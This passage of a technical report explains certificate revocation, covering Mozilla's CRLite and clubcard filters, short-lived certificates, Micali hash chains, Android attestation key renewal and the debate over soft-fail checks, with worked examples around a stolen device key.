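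Suppose an issuer has 21 certificates with serial numbers 10 to 30, and has revoked numbers 12, 17 and 19. The level 1 filter has seven bits, numbered 0 to 6, and a certificate's position is the remainder when its serial number is divided by 7. Numbers 12 and 19 set bit 5, and number 17 sets bit 3. Three good certificates, 10, 24 and 26, also have remainders of 3 or 5, so level 1 falsely matches them.

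Since the issuer knows all 21 certificates, it can find these mistakes and store them in a level 2 filter. That filter will wrongly match one revoked certificate, number 19, which goes into level 3:

| Level | Certificates stored | Divide by | Bits set to 1 | Matched by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12, 17, 19 (revoked) | 7 | 3, 5 | 10, 24, 26 |
| 2 | 10, 24, 26 (good) | 5 | 0, 1, 4 | 19 |
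| 3 | 19 (revoked) | 2 | 1 | None |

A verifier starts at level 1 and stops at the first level that does not match. Number 15 has remainder 1 at level 1, where the bit is 0, so it is good. Number 17 matches level 1 but not level 2, so it is revoked. Number 24 matches levels 1 and 2 but not level 3, so it is good. Number 19 matches all three levels, so it is revoked. The verifier gets the right answer for all 21 certificates.

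The three filters use 14 bits, while a list of three serial numbers of the length Let's Encrypt uses needs 432 bits. There are 1,330 ways to choose three certificates out of 21, so any encoding needs at least 11 bits to distinguish every choice.

If the issuer now creates certificate number 31, the certificate will match all three levels and look revoked, although it is not. A verifier must therefore use the cascade only for certificates that the cascade's builder knew about.

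Real Bloom filters use better hash functions than remainders, and the full cascade has more levels. In January 2017, Larisch and colleagues encoded 12.7 million revocations in 10 MB, with daily updates averaging 580 kB. That was 6.6 bits per revocation, compared with 110 in a CRLSet.

As the web grew, so did Mozilla's cascade, which reached about 18 MB by mid-2024, with 800 kB of updates a day and a new cascade every 10 days. Schanck estimates that a user would have downloaded 26 MB every 10 days, and gives this as one reason Mozilla had never turned CRLite on for everyone.

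### Clubcards

Schanck, who works at Mozilla, replaced the cascade with a structure he calls a clubcard. It needs only two levels, an idea from the cryptographer Mike Hamburg, and it uses ribbon filters instead of Bloom filters.

A ribbon filter is a table of bits. A certificate's hash selects some of the table's rows, all within a window of 256 rows (the ribbon). For each column, the verifier computes 1 if an odd number of the selected bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. To fill in the table, the builder writes an equation for each certificate that sets the result it should produce, then solves the equations together.

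At level 1, the equations require every revoked certificate to give 0 in each of *k* columns. A good certificate has a 1 in 2ᵏ chance of also giving 0 in all of them. At level 2, which has one column, the equations require revoked certificates to give 0 and the good certificates that gave all 0s at level 1 to give 1. The builder knows which good certificates those are, so it can correct every mistake without a third level.

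On 31 October 2024, Mozilla's servers had records of 903 million live certificates, and CAs had revoked 8.7 million of them. With six columns, about 1 in 64 of the unrevoked certificates, or 14 million, would pass level 1. Level 2 would have to separate those from the 8.7 million revoked ones. Schanck's size formula gives about 9.5 MB for the two levels, compared with the 15.1 MB that a Bloom-filter cascade needed for the same data.

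The clubcard Mozilla produced was smaller, at 7.0 MB, because Schanck also divided the certificates by issuer. Each issuer gets its own small filter with a suitable number of columns, and the clubcard combines these filters in one file. An issuer that has revoked nothing takes up no room in the tables.

### How small a list can be

The number of possible sets of revoked certificates puts a limit on compression, as in the example with 1,330. For *n* certificates of which *r* are revoked, the minimum size in bits is approximately

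*n · H(r/n)*, where *H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)*

*H* is the binary entropy function, which measures how uncertain a yes-or-no answer is. It is 0 if all certificates are good or all are revoked, and peaks at 1 if half are revoked. For 31 October, r/n is 0.0096 and H(r/n) is 0.078. Multiplying H(r/n) by 903 million gives about 71 million bits, or 8.8 MB.

The 7.0 MB clubcard can be smaller than this supposed minimum because the formula assumes that every set of 8.7 million certificates is equally likely to be the revoked one, but some issuers revoke a far larger share of their certificates than others do. Suppose two issuers have 1,000 certificates each, and one has revoked 100 while the other has revoked none. Encoding them as a single group of 2,000 with 5 percent revoked takes 573 bits. Encoding them separately takes 469 bits for the first issuer and none for the second, plus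 a short note recording which is which.

Adding up the minimum for each issuer gives a lower bound of 6.31 MB, and the real clubcard was 10.9 percent above it. Certificates that expire at about the same time also tend to have similar revocation rates, so a finer division would lower the bound further:

| Encoding of the data for 31 October 2024 | Size |
|---|---|
| Bloom-filter cascade | 15.1 MB |
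| Lower bound, all certificates together | 8.8 MB |
| Clubcard, divided by issuer | 7.0 MB |
| Lower bound, divided by issuer | 6.31 MB |
| Lower bound, divided by issuer and hour of expiry | 5.17 MB |

The last figure is hard to reach in practice because the file has to describe each group, and with thousands of small groups those descriptions use up some of the savings. Schanck was working on a way to choose the groups automatically.

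### Updates every six hours

Mozilla occasionally publishes a full snapshot and, in between, small clubcards that contain only the new revocations, so a verifier doesn't need a new 7 MB file each time a CA revokes something. The verifier searches the snapshot and all later updates, and treats a certificate as revoked if any of them lists it.

Schanck calculated how much data a user would download each day under different schedules:

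| Time between updates | Time between snapshots | Data per user per day |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 20 days | 493 kB |
| 12 hours | 45 days | 279 kB |
| 24 hours | 90 days | 193 kB |
| 48 hours | 180 days | 150 kB |

The schedules with longer intervals use less data because their snapshots are less frequent. Updates account for about 107 kB a day in every row, because Schanck assumes that an update covering twice the time is twice as large. He lengthens both intervals together to limit how many clubcards a verifier must search, which stays between 80 and 90 in all four schedules. Searching each one takes about 10 microseconds, so a full check takes less than a millisecond. A verifier that could tolerate about 7 milliseconds per check could have six-hour updates and 180-day snapshots for the same 150 kB a day.

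The table's figures are also based on a compression method that Firefox did not yet support, which reduced the average six-hour update to 26.8 kB. With the method in use at the time, updates in the week after 31 October averaged 54.3 kB. At that size, the six-hour schedule would require about 600 kB a day.

Frequent updates greatly reduce the age of the status statement in the formula for the exposure window. Unless the contractor could block the updates, a control server with a CRLite-style list updated every 12 hours would have refused the laptop by day 6, instead of possibly accepting it until day 16.

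APNIC still criticizes lists and calls web revocation "same-week service in a nanosecond world", because attackers can now break in and steal data within hours. Twelve-hour updates partly address this criticism, but neither a list nor a query to the issuer can shorten the time it takes to discover a theft.

### Certificates outside the list

When Mozilla turned on the new CRLite in Nightly, the test version of Firefox, it handled 93 percent of revocation checks. Another 5 percent were for certificates that the user's clubcards did not cover, and 2 percent came from users who had not downloaded any clubcards.

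Schanck has no exact breakdown of the uncovered certificates, but thinks most were very new. A log can take up to 24 hours to publish a certificate after accepting it. Each clubcard therefore lists the period it covers for each log, and Firefox excludes a safety margin, usually 24 hours, at both ends of that period. This prevents the error with certificate number 31, but it also means that Firefox can't use CRLite for a certificate issued in the last day or so. A planned change to the logs would let Firefox identify entries by their position instead of their time, making the margin unnecessary.

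The other uncovered certificates probably came from private CAs, which don't normally use the public logs. Most device certificates also come from private CAs, so Mozilla's list wouldn't protect the gateway. The gateway's issuer could build a similar list quite easily, though, because it can find every certificate it has signed in its own records, without public logs.

### When a CA revokes millions at once

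The size of a clubcard depends on how many certificates are revoked, so a serious incident could make it grow suddenly. Schanck considers a CA that issues 2 million certificates a day, each valid for 90 days. It has 180 million certificates, of which 0.1 percent are normally revoked. He assumes the clubcard is 13 percent larger than the lower bound, so the CA's share of the file is 1.13 × 180 million × H(0.001) bits, or 0.29 MB.

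He then supposes that the CA discovers a fault that affected a week's certificates, 14 million in all. The table applies his formula to several outcomes:

| Certificates the CA revokes | Divided by issuer | Divided by issuer and expiry |
|---|---|---|
| The usual 0.1 percent | 0.29 MB | 0.29 MB |
| Half of one week's | 6.1 MB | 2.24 MB |
| All of one week's | 10.1 MB | 0.27 MB |
| Half of all 180 million | 25.4 MB | 25.4 MB |

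Schanck gives a size of 10.6 MB for revoking the whole week when certificates are divided by issuer. The figure should be 10.1 MB, because he uses 8.5 percent as the share of revoked certificates and the actual share is about 7.9 percent. The difference does not affect his argument.

When certificates are grouped by expiry, revoking all of the week's certificates takes less space than revoking half of them, or even none. The 14 million certificates expire at around the same time, so their groups contain no other certificates. If every certificate in a group is revoked, the file only has to record that the whole group is revoked. If half are, the file has to distinguish them one by one, which takes the most space.

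The clubcards that Schanck tested are divided only by issuer, so a mass revocation at one large CA could more than double a 7 MB snapshot. This would matter little for a desktop browser, but a device on a slow or metered connection would have its largest download just when the update was most urgent. Mozilla said in 2025 that it was developing ways to divide clubcards that would handle mass revocations better.

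### CRLite in use

Mozilla tried the new CRLite in Firefox 135 and 136 and planned to turn it on for all desktop users in version 137, due on 1 April 2025, according to Feisty Duck's *mozilla fixes certificate revocation checking*. In August 2025, Mozilla confirmed the desktop release and reported that users were downloading an average of 300 kB a day, made up of a 4 MB snapshot every 45 days and an update every 12 hours. The daily average is half the size of a CRLSet, yet CRLite includes every revocation Mozilla can find. The snapshot had shrunk since the previous autumn because there were about half as many revocations to encode.

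Connections also became faster. As the share of revocation checks using CRLite rose from zero to 80 percent, the median time for a TLS handshake, the exchange that sets up an encrypted connection, fell from 56.4 to 39.9 milliseconds. Most of the gain probably came from avoiding OCSP requests, which had delayed the handshake by a median of 100 milliseconds. Mozilla announced that Firefox 142 would stop making these requests for ordinary website certificates, where the CA checks only that the applicant controls the domain name.

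Developers then turned on CRLite downloads for Android in Firefox 145, according to the Mozilla bug tracker entry *Enable CRLite on mobile* (jschanck). Larisch and colleagues had suggested in 2017 that CRLite would suit mobile devices, when no major mobile browser checked for revocations.

In 2026, the same data began to reach programs other than browsers. Ubuntu's *Addressing Linux's Missing PKI Infrastructure* explains that Windows and macOS fetch CRLs centrally, while on Linux each application has to fetch its own, and most tools apart from browsers don't. The project's program, upki, downloads Mozilla's filters and lets any application on the machine check them. A beta version appeared on 10 June 2026. In Ubuntu's preview that summer, the download tool curl refused to connect to a test site with a revoked certificate.

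upki gets its filters from a server run by Ubuntu's publisher, Canonical, which copies them from Mozilla, and a large organization can point its machines to a different source. An isolated network could therefore keep its own copy and have someone bring in new files. Ubuntu's aim was to include upki by default in version 26.10.

A full list is still inefficient for a verifier that makes few checks. The sample OCSP exchange by Ito and colleagues takes about 1 kB, so 300 kB a day would cover about 290 exchanges. A sensor that talks to one server does not need the status of every website, and would do better with OCSP, a stapled response or its own issuer's short list.

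### Numbering the certificates

CRLite has to work with the certificates that CAs already issue, whose serial numbers are long and random. *Let's Revoke* (Smith, Dickinson and Seamons, 2020) proposed a simpler list for CAs willing to add a new field to each certificate. The CA numbers its certificates in order, starting from 0 for each expiry date, and publishes one row of bits per date. To revoke certificate number 7, it changes bit 7 from 0 to 1. A verifier reads the issuer, expiry date and number from the certificate and checks the corresponding bit. When the date passes, the verifier deletes the row.

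A row of bits for a million certificates takes 125 kB before compression, and it compresses well because most of the bits are 0. In a simulation with 100 million certificates, 2 percent of them revoked, Smith and colleagues estimated daily updates of 114 kB, against 408 kB for CRLite. That comparison was with CRLite's older cascade, however, and clubcards have since removed most of the advantage. When Schanck encoded a million simulated certificates with 10,000 revoked, the clubcard took 11.1 kB and the compressed row of bits 12.8 kB, with a theoretical minimum of 10.1 kB. A better compression method reduced the row to 10.2 kB, so numbering the certificates could still take slightly less space.

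On the web, that small gain would require every CA to change its certificates, and the list would not cover certificates issued before the change. A device maker that runs its own CA could number its certificates from the start. Its verifiers could then read the list without hash functions or equations, and a device with little memory could download only the rows for the certificates it needs to check. This would reduce privacy somewhat, because the request would reveal those certificates' issuer and expiry dates.

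## Letting credentials expire instead of revoking them

Status queries and revocation lists both require information to reach the verifier after the issuer revokes a certificate. Certificates that last only a few days avoid this requirement. The issuer stops renewing the certificate, and once it expires, every verifier with a working clock rejects it. A thief gains nothing by blocking the verifier's traffic, because the verifier needs no message to reject an expired certificate. Almost all software already checks expiry dates, while many programs ignore Must-Staple and delta CRLs.

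### Who decides how fresh is fresh enough

*Can We Eliminate Certificate Revocation Lists?* (1998), by the cryptographer Ronald Rivest, makes the classic argument for this approach. Rivest argued that the verifier, not the issuer, should decide how recent the evidence must be, because the verifier suffers if it accepts a bad certificate. In his example, an electronic badge-checker at the door of a sensitive room may need proof of employment no more than a day old, which a company that publishes its CRL weekly cannot provide. He concluded that periodic CRLs are wrong because they put the issuer's timetable ahead of the verifier's needs.

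Rivest also wanted the presenter to fetch the proof, since the presenter can reach the issuer as easily as the verifier can and may reuse the same proof elsewhere. A busy server can require a client's proof to be at most a week old, and needn't keep track of the client until it returns. Rivest proposed this for efficiency, but it is the only arrangement that works when a gateway with a mobile connection has to satisfy a control server on an isolated network.

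Rivest argued that the simplest proof of freshness is a newly issued certificate. A verifier that accepts month-old evidence may admit someone the company fired last week. Requiring a certificate issued today prevents this, because the company won't issue one to a former employee.

Rivest was unimpressed by the guarantee behind an ordinary certificate, which is that it is good until it expires, "Unless, of course, you hear that it has been revoked." He proposed a certificate with two end dates. The issuer guarantees it until the first date. Between the two dates, it is probably good, and a careful verifier may ask for a newer one. Nobody should accept it after the second date. For example, a control server might log routine readings from a gateway whose certificate is only probably good, but require a guaranteed one before letting the gateway change any settings.

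Rivest left stolen keys to separate organizations, which he called suicide bureaus. Ordinary certificates would stay valid after a theft. The owner of a stolen key signs a note with that key declaring it dead, and the bureaus pass the note around. Until a bureau receives such a note, it issues dated "certificates of health" for the key, which the presenter shows along with its other certificates. The verifier again decides how recent they must be. A bureau can only act on reported thefts, though, so the contractor who copied the gateway's key could have shown a current certificate of health until day 3.

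### The case for keeping lists

McDaniel and Rubin (2001), in *A response to "can we eliminate certificate revocation lists?"*, replied that Rivest's objections depended on assumptions about where people use certificates, not on anything inherent in CRLs. They found that CRLs were the most efficient choice in some of the three settings they analyzed. They also proposed "revocation on demand", a design that uses CRLs to provide timely information.

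They also disputed who bears the risk. In *Nonmonotonicity, User Interfaces, and Risk Assessment in Certificate Revocation*, Li and Feigenbaum summarize the argument with the example of a shopper who sends a credit card number to an impostor's website. The shopper's liability is limited, but the real merchant's reputation suffers, so the merchant may have more to lose.

Li and Feigenbaum side with Rivest on this point. Most of the damage to the merchant comes from the theft of its key, and one more defrauded shopper adds little. In any case, neither the merchant nor the CA can make the shopper's browser follow a rule. Even an insurer that covers the loss can only ask afterwards for proof that the shopper followed its policy. The verifier decides whether to accept the certificate, regardless of who pays for the loss.

 

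Li and Feigenbaum agree with McDaniel and Rubin about efficiency. A company's internal web server that checks many employees does better to download one list than to make every employee fetch a proof. When browsers do the checking, however, there are many of them and each checks only a few certificates, so a web server should obtain one short proof and show it to all its visitors.

Li and Feigenbaum also reduce the verifier's decision to two conditions. Let *u* be the time of use, *f* the latest time at which the issuer is known to have stood by the certificate, and *d* the greatest age the verifier allows. The verifier accepts the certificate if

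*start date ≤ u ≤ expiry date*, and *f ≥ u − d*

A renewed certificate is itself a status statement, because it moves *f* forward just as a new CRL or OCSP response does. Expiry has the practical advantage that nearly all verifiers check it, whereas many never set *d*, so a short lifetime imposes a limit even on verifiers whose owners never considered one. However, the issuer chooses that limit, which is what Rivest objected to in CRLs.

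### Four-day certificates

In 2012, *Towards Short-Lived Certificates*, by Topalovic, Saeta and colleagues, revived the idea for the web after break-ins at the CAs Comodo and DigiNotar had led to fraudulent certificates. A site owner would still buy a certificate for a year, but would receive a web address instead of a file. Every day, a program on the site's server would download a certificate valid for four days from that address. The team chose four days to match the average time clients kept an OCSP response, so a stolen key would be useful for about as long as it already was under OCSP.

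If one day's download fails, the server's current certificate still works for a few more days, which gives the owner and the CA time to fix the fault. To revoke the certificate, the CA removes it from its store, so later downloads fail.

Topalovic and colleagues built a working CA and an add-on for the Apache web server. Their CA could sign certificates in two ways, each with a weakness. It could sign on request, which required keeping its private key on an online machine, although the hardware holding the key could block the signing of anything valid for more than a few days. It could also sign batches in advance and keep the key offline, but an attacker who broke into the online store could then steal certificates for future dates. The attacker would still need the sites' private keys to use them.

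A short lifetime does not help if people override it. In *Short Lived Certificates*, a mailing-list exchange from July 2012, Rowley (2012) agreed with Brad Hill's warning that most browsers let users click past an expired certificate. Expiry was perhaps the most common innocent fault, and most users would assume that a certificate a few days out of date was safe. Topalovic and colleagues recommended that browsers refuse such certificates outright. This is less of a problem for a control server, which has no user to click past the warning, though an engineer could still switch off the date check.

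Software can also skip the check without being configured to. When a browser returns to a site, it can resume an earlier session using a stored secret instead of exchanging certificates again. *SoK* (2019), a study of delegation and revocation on the web, reports that when browsers resumed a session, they did not check whether the certificate was still valid. A malicious server could issue a secret that lasted seven days and extend it at every visit, so a regular visitor's browser might keep trusting the server long after its certificate had expired. As with FreeRADIUS, expiry limits trust only if the verifier checks the dates each time it makes a decision.

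### A chain of daily proofs

Issuing a new certificate every day requires a new signature each time. Silvio Micali's hash chain, described earlier, provides the same daily assurance with much less computation. Rivest recommended it for online agents that revalidate certificates signed by an offline CA.

A small chain shows how it works. Let the one-way function *F* square a number and keep the remainder after dividing by 3,233. For a gateway certificate that lasts six days, the issuer picks the secret number 123 and applies *F* six times:

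123 → 2197 → 3173 → 367 → 2136 → 733 → 611

The issuer puts the last value, 611, in the certificate and keeps the others secret. Each day, it releases the next value to the left, and the verifier works forward again:

| Day | Value released | Verifier's calculation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 733 | 733 → 611 |
| 2 | 2136 | 2136 → 733 → 611 |
| 3 | 367 | 367 → 2136 → 733 → 611 |
| 4 | None, because the issuer has revoked the certificate | No value to check |

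Suppose the contractor copies the gateway's key on day 0, when the issuer signs this certificate. For three days, the contractor can collect the released values like anyone else. On day 4, the issuer revokes the certificate before releasing 3173. The control server accepts only a number that leads to 611 in exactly four steps, but the contractor's latest number, 367, takes only three. To go back one more step, the contractor would need a number whose square leaves a remainder of 367. Trying every number would be easy with numbers this small, but Micali's values are 100 bits long, so there are about 10³⁰ to try.

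Anyone can deliver the value to an offline control server, because a false value fails the calculation and a genuine one works only for its own certificate. The gateway can present it, or an engineer can bring it in on a smart card, as Slagell and Bonilla suggest. The value is less than 13 bytes, compared with 931 for the sample OCSP response. A verifier can also save the last value it checked to shorten later checks. If the control server has stored the value 367 from day 3, it can check a value for day 5 in two steps instead of five.

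The scheme also lets the issuer announce a revocation. The issuer picks a second secret, N₀, and puts *F*(N₀) in the certificate. When it revokes the certificate, it publishes N₀, which proves the revocation to anyone who sees it. The contractor will not pass N₀ on to the control server, but the server will refuse the certificate anyway because the contractor cannot present that day's value.

The issuer must guard a secret for every certificate. It must also fix the interval between proofs when it signs the certificate, which Slagell and Bonilla count as a second drawback. Hourly proofs for a year would need a chain of 8,760 steps, and a verifier that had not stored a recent value might have to repeat nearly all of them. *Scalable certificate validation and simplified PKI management*, a later patent (Micali, 2014), describes a secure hardware device that generates the chain and gives only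 the final value to the party that provides the certificate. The secrets still exist, but they are kept in a safer place.

A hash chain also requires new software in every verifier, while any existing verifier can read a renewed certificate. That is probably the main reason the web adopted short-lived certificates instead.

### Expiry on the web

For years, the CA/Browser Forum required every certificate to contain a pointer to revocation data, which removed much of the incentive to use short-lived certificates. In *Short-lived certs*, a post to a Mozilla discussion group, Markham (2014) argued for dropping the pointers from short-lived certificates so that browsers could skip the revocation check and connect faster. He reasoned that a fraudulent three-day certificate without pointers is about as dangerous as a stolen one-year certificate with them, because the thief can staple a captured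 OCSP response that is valid for three days. The idea had already met significant opposition in the Forum in 2012.

In 2023, the CA/Browser Forum accepted letting short-lived certificates expire instead of revoking them. *TLS Certificate Lifetimes Will Officially Reduce to 47 Days* (Davidson, 2025) explains that these certificates do not require CRL or OCSP support. The rule originally covered certificates valid for up to ten days, but the limit has been seven days since 15 March 2026.

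Let's Encrypt issued its first six-day certificate to itself on 19 February 2025 and immediately revoked it to observe the whole life cycle. According to *We Issued Our First Six Day Cert*, by ISRG, the nonprofit that runs Let's Encrypt, the new certificates would contain no OCSP or CRL addresses, although the first one still had an OCSP address. In January 2026, *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available* (McPherrin, 2026) announced that anyone could request them.

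Let's Encrypt's six-day certificates last 160 hours, eight hours less than the seven-day limit. According to a reply in the Let's Encrypt forum thread *Questions regarding "Announcing Six Day and IP Address Certificate Options in 2025"*, the margin protects against mistakes in date arithmetic. Let's Encrypt had once issued 90-day certificates that were valid for one second too long.

Few site owners seem to have switched. McPherrin said that Let's Encrypt had no plan to make the short lifetime its default, because not everyone has automated renewal. In July 2026, Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans* reported that the vast majority of its certificates were still valid for 90 days.

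The lifetimes of ordinary certificates are getting shorter too. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) set a timetable for cutting the maximum from 398 days to 47 by March 2029. Clint Wilson of Apple proposed the ballot, and all four browser makers (Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla) voted for it. Of the 30 CAs that voted, 25 were in favor and five abstained. Davidson explains that 47 days is the sum of one 31-day month, half of a 30-day month and one spare day.

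According to the ballot, certificate status services fail too often to protect people at the scale of the internet. They can be slow, out of date or bad for privacy, and they depend on several parties doing their part. CAs do not always revoke certificates on time, even when the rules require it, but expiry dates are "incredibly reliable". With shorter lifetimes, fewer certificates need revoking before they expire, and those that do have less time left to run.

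This argument applies well to browsers that make live queries or check nothing at all, but it is weaker for Firefox, where CRLite provides nearly complete revocation information without queries, delays or loss of privacy. The ballot's better argument, which applies even to a perfect revocation system, is that the facts in a certificate can become untrue without anyone reporting it, for instance when a domain name changes hands. An issuer can't revoke a certificate over a change it hasn't heard about, but an expiry date forces it to check again.

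A lifetime of 47 days is still far too long to replace revocation. The table applies the earlier formula to the stolen gateway key. With expiry or a daily proof, the issuer has only to stop renewing on day 4, so the one-day wait to publish a new list disappears:

| Arrangement | Discovery and issuer's delay | Life of the last certificate or statement | Clock error | Longest exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
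| 47-day certificate, no status checks | 4 days | 47 days | 1 day | 52 days |
| Ten-day CRL, no age limit | 5 days | 10 days | 1 day | 16 days |
| 160-hour certificate | 4 days | 6.7 days | 1 day | 11.7 days |
| Four-day certificate | 4 days | 4 days | 1 day | 9 days |
| Daily hash-chain value | 4 days | 1 day | 1 day | 6 days |

### Renewing the certificate but keeping the key

Every row of that table includes the three days before anyone noticed the theft. Expiry can end the use of a stolen credential even if nobody notices the theft, but only if the gateway replaces its key as well as its certificate.

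Many designs keep the same key when a certificate is renewed. The add-on built by Topalovic and colleagues checks that the public key in each new certificate has not changed. *Atlas* (2026), a system that provides household and industrial devices from different makers with certificates from public CAs, lets each device keep the private key it received at manufacture unless a compromise occurs. Certificates are not secret, so a thief who has the key may well be able to obtain each renewed certificate and keep using the key until someone discovers the theft.

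If the gateway instead generates a new key pair for every 160-hour certificate, the contractor's copy becomes useless within 7.7 days of the theft, even if nobody notices it. That figure allows a day for clock error. The gateway must identify itself to the issuer with a different key, preferably one that its hardware does not export. Otherwise, the contractor could use the stolen key to request a new certificate. This approach also assumes that the contractor no longer has access to the gateway and so cannot copy the next key.

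### What expiry asks of a device

With short lifetimes, verifiers don't have to query for revocation status, but the issuer has to keep signing new certificates for every device. If all of Let's Encrypt's 387 million certificates had needed renewal every three days, it would have signed almost 1,500 certificates a second. That is slightly more than the number of OCSP responses it would have signed per second at two per certificate each week.

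The issuer must also stay reachable. Topalovic and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could take a CA's customers' sites offline by flooding the CA with traffic, but the attack would have to last for days. They suggest that the CA accept requests only from customers' known addresses, or sign certificates in advance and let a company used to handling such attacks distribute them. In a factory, an issuer's failure would eventually disable every device at about the same time, whether or not anyone had stolen a key.

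The harder problem is a legitimate device that loses its connection. ISRG advises renewing six-day certificates every two to three days, which leaves 3.7 to 4.7 days of validity when the next renewal is due. That is ample for a web server but too short for a gateway that connects once a month. For longer certificates, ISRG's *Decreasing Certificate Lifetimes to 45 Days* describes renewing about two thirds of the way through the lifetime as acceptable. On that schedule, a device with a 45-day certificate could connect on day 29, skip renewal because it was too early, and have only 16 days left. A device with an unreliable connection should therefore renew every time it connects, so that it can then stay offline for nearly the certificate's full lifetime.

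*Atlas* starts renewing credentials 30 days before they expire. Devices that connect only occasionally usually synchronize through a local gateway, which forwards their renewal requests to the maker's cloud service. This helps a device without internet access only if it can reach the gateway.

Another solution is to load a device with future certificates in advance, as some designs for cars that exchange safety messages do. A larger supply lets an honest car go longer without a connection, but *A Survey of Security and Privacy Issues in V2X Communication Systems* (2022) shows that it also gives a dishonest car more time before it can be blocked. If a car stores one week's certificates at a time, the system can refuse to send the next set, and the car runs out of valid certificates within seven days. If it stores three years' worth, other cars will accept its messages for all three years.

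A hash chain makes the gap easier to bridge but does not remove the trade-off. The device can hold a certificate for years and needs only a few bytes to keep it valid. The issuer could broadcast those bytes by radio or satellite to devices that cannot send requests, because the bytes do not need to be secret once released.

### Android's renewable attestation keys

Google's Remote Key Provisioning applies expiry to attestation on Android phones. An app's server may need proof that a cryptographic key is held in a phone's secure hardware, and the phone provides it by signing a statement with an attestation key. Phone makers used to install these attestation keys in the factory. To stop servers from tracking individual phones, they put the same key in a whole batch of phones, typically 100,000 or more. If a thief extracted the key from one phone, Google could either revoke it, which would break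 attestation for the whole batch, or let the thief keep using it.

Remote Key Provisioning replaces the shared key in four steps:

1. In the factory, the maker records a public key unique to each phone and sends it to Google. The matching private key stays in the phone's secure hardware.
2. Once the phone is online, its secure hardware generates new attestation key pairs and sends Google their public keys in a request authenticated with the phone's own key.
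3. Google checks the request against the factory record and returns certificates for the new keys.
4. The phone uses different attestation keys for different apps, and fetches replacements before the certificates expire.

Google introduced the system with Android 12 and required it for new devices with Android 13. In 2022, it said the certificates would generally last up to two months. Because the phone replaces the keys as well as the certificates, a stolen attestation key stops working within that time even if nobody reports it. A thief who extracts the phone's permanent key could still request new certificates, but Google can refuse that phone without affecting others.

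A phone that stays offline too long runs out of valid certificates. Some phones can then fall back on a factory key, which keeps attestation working but brings back the old weakness. On phones without one, the request for an attested key fails, and Android can signal the app to retry once the phone is online. The phone otherwise works as usual.

This failure is mild for phones because the app normally sends the attestation result to a server over the internet, so a phone that can deliver an attestation can usually renew its certificates first. A gateway that reaches its control server over a plant network with no route to the issuer cannot. Two months is also a long time to keep accepting a key known to be stolen, so Google publishes a list of revoked attestation certificates for servers to check.

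## What to do when no status arrives: the record of soft-fail on the web

Verifiers refuse expired certificates, and hardly anyone disputes that rule. The decision is harder when a certificate has not expired but the verifier can't find out whether the issuer has revoked it. Liu, Tome and colleagues (2015) point out in *An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI* that the certificate standard labels this status "undetermined" and does not specify how to handle it.

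Short-lived certificates have hard-fail built in, while OCSP and CRLs let each verifier choose between hard-fail and soft-fail. Nearly all browser makers chose soft-fail, and the web now has a long record of the results.

### Why browsers accept certificates without a status

Adam Langley of Google explains in *No, don't enable revocation checking* (ImperialViolet, 2014) why browsers had no real alternative to soft-fail, then argues that soft-fail makes online checks worthless.

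Some revocation queries fail because of ordinary network trouble, and a browser that rejected the certificate each time would show its users random errors. Users would probably blame the browser because, as Liu and colleagues note, a less strict browser would load the same page.

Captive portals cause a problem that is harder to solve. A hotel's Wi-Fi network may block internet access until a guest pays, including access to the responder that provides the status of the payment page's certificate. Under hard-fail, the browser won't load the payment page until it reaches the responder, which it can't do until the guest pays. Mutton (2014), in *Certificate revocation*, an article for the internet monitoring company Netcraft, notes that a portal could staple its own status or let OCSP traffic through. GRC's *The case for "OCSP Must-Staple"* argues that portals would have done this from the start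 if browsers had always been strict. That may well be true, but portals that hadn't yet made either change would still have locked out users of the first strict browser.

Hard-fail would also make many sites depend on one server. In a 2011 post on ImperialViolet, Langley imagined that the CA Verisign corrupted its revocation database and took six hours to rebuild it. Strict browsers would refuse large parts of the web during that time. The two-hour Comodo failure in 2018 shows that this scenario was plausible. Langley also feared that attackers would start flooding responders with traffic, since taking down one responder would block access to every site that relied on it, and he doubted that CAs could afford the defenses. Liu and colleagues find this less worrying because caching networks can deliver CRLs and OCSP responses like any other file.

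### Where the attacker sits

To impersonate a website with a stolen key, an attacker must first get hold of the victim's traffic. Langley goes through the places where an attacker could do this, and asks whether the attacker could also block the browser's status query from there. He then adds a case in which the attacker needs no traffic at all:

| What the attacker does | Can the attacker block the query? | Value of a soft-fail check, according to Langley |
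|---|---|---|
| Runs a fake Wi-Fi access point, or works at the user's internet provider | Yes | None |
| Controls the cables into a country | Yes | None |
| Intercepts traffic near the website's server | No | None in practice |
| Redirects the site's domain name to another server | No | None in practice |
| Emails the victim a signed program | Not without further access | Considerable |

The first two rows are hard to dispute, since all of the victim's traffic, including the status query, passes through the attacker.

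In 2011, Langley wrote on ImperialViolet that revocation would work against attackers near the server, because users could still reach the CA and would receive a firm "revoked". By 2014, he had changed his mind and gave two reasons. The attacker can staple a good response saved from before the revocation, and people usually notice a redirected domain name before that response expires. The attacker can also get a new certificate, because CAs test whether an applicant controls a site by sending an email or looking for a special page, and this attacker controls the site. If the owner has the new certificate revoked, the attacker can go to another CA.

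The stapling argument is the weaker of the two. A saved response is valid for at most ten days under the CA/Browser Forum's rules, while certificates in 2014 could be valid for years, so even a soft-fail check would greatly shorten a long attack. Langley gives no figures for how long redirections last. The argument about new certificates is strong for websites but doesn't apply to most devices. The gateway's issuer knows which devices it made and would not give the contractor a certificate just because the contractor had redirected some traffic.

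Langley makes an exception for signed programs because an attacker can email one to a victim from anywhere. If the victim's computer checks the signer's certificate online, the attacker must also block that check, which is much harder than sending an email. Mutton adds two cases from the web, where a CA may revoke the certificate of a site with a deceptive name, such as paypol.com, or of a domain name that has changed hands. The operator of such a site may have no control over its visitors' other traffic, including the revocation check.

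The stolen gateway key is closer to this exception than to the browser cases. The contractor is impersonating a client and can connect from a laptop anywhere the control server accepts connections, but that gives the contractor no control over traffic between the server and the issuer. A server making soft-fail queries would therefore reject the laptop once the responder reported the revocation, unless the contractor could also interfere with the plant's network. Langley's verdict that soft-fail is "completely useless" is sound for a browser on hostile Wi-Fi, but too strong for a server that checks its clients.

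### Heartbleed

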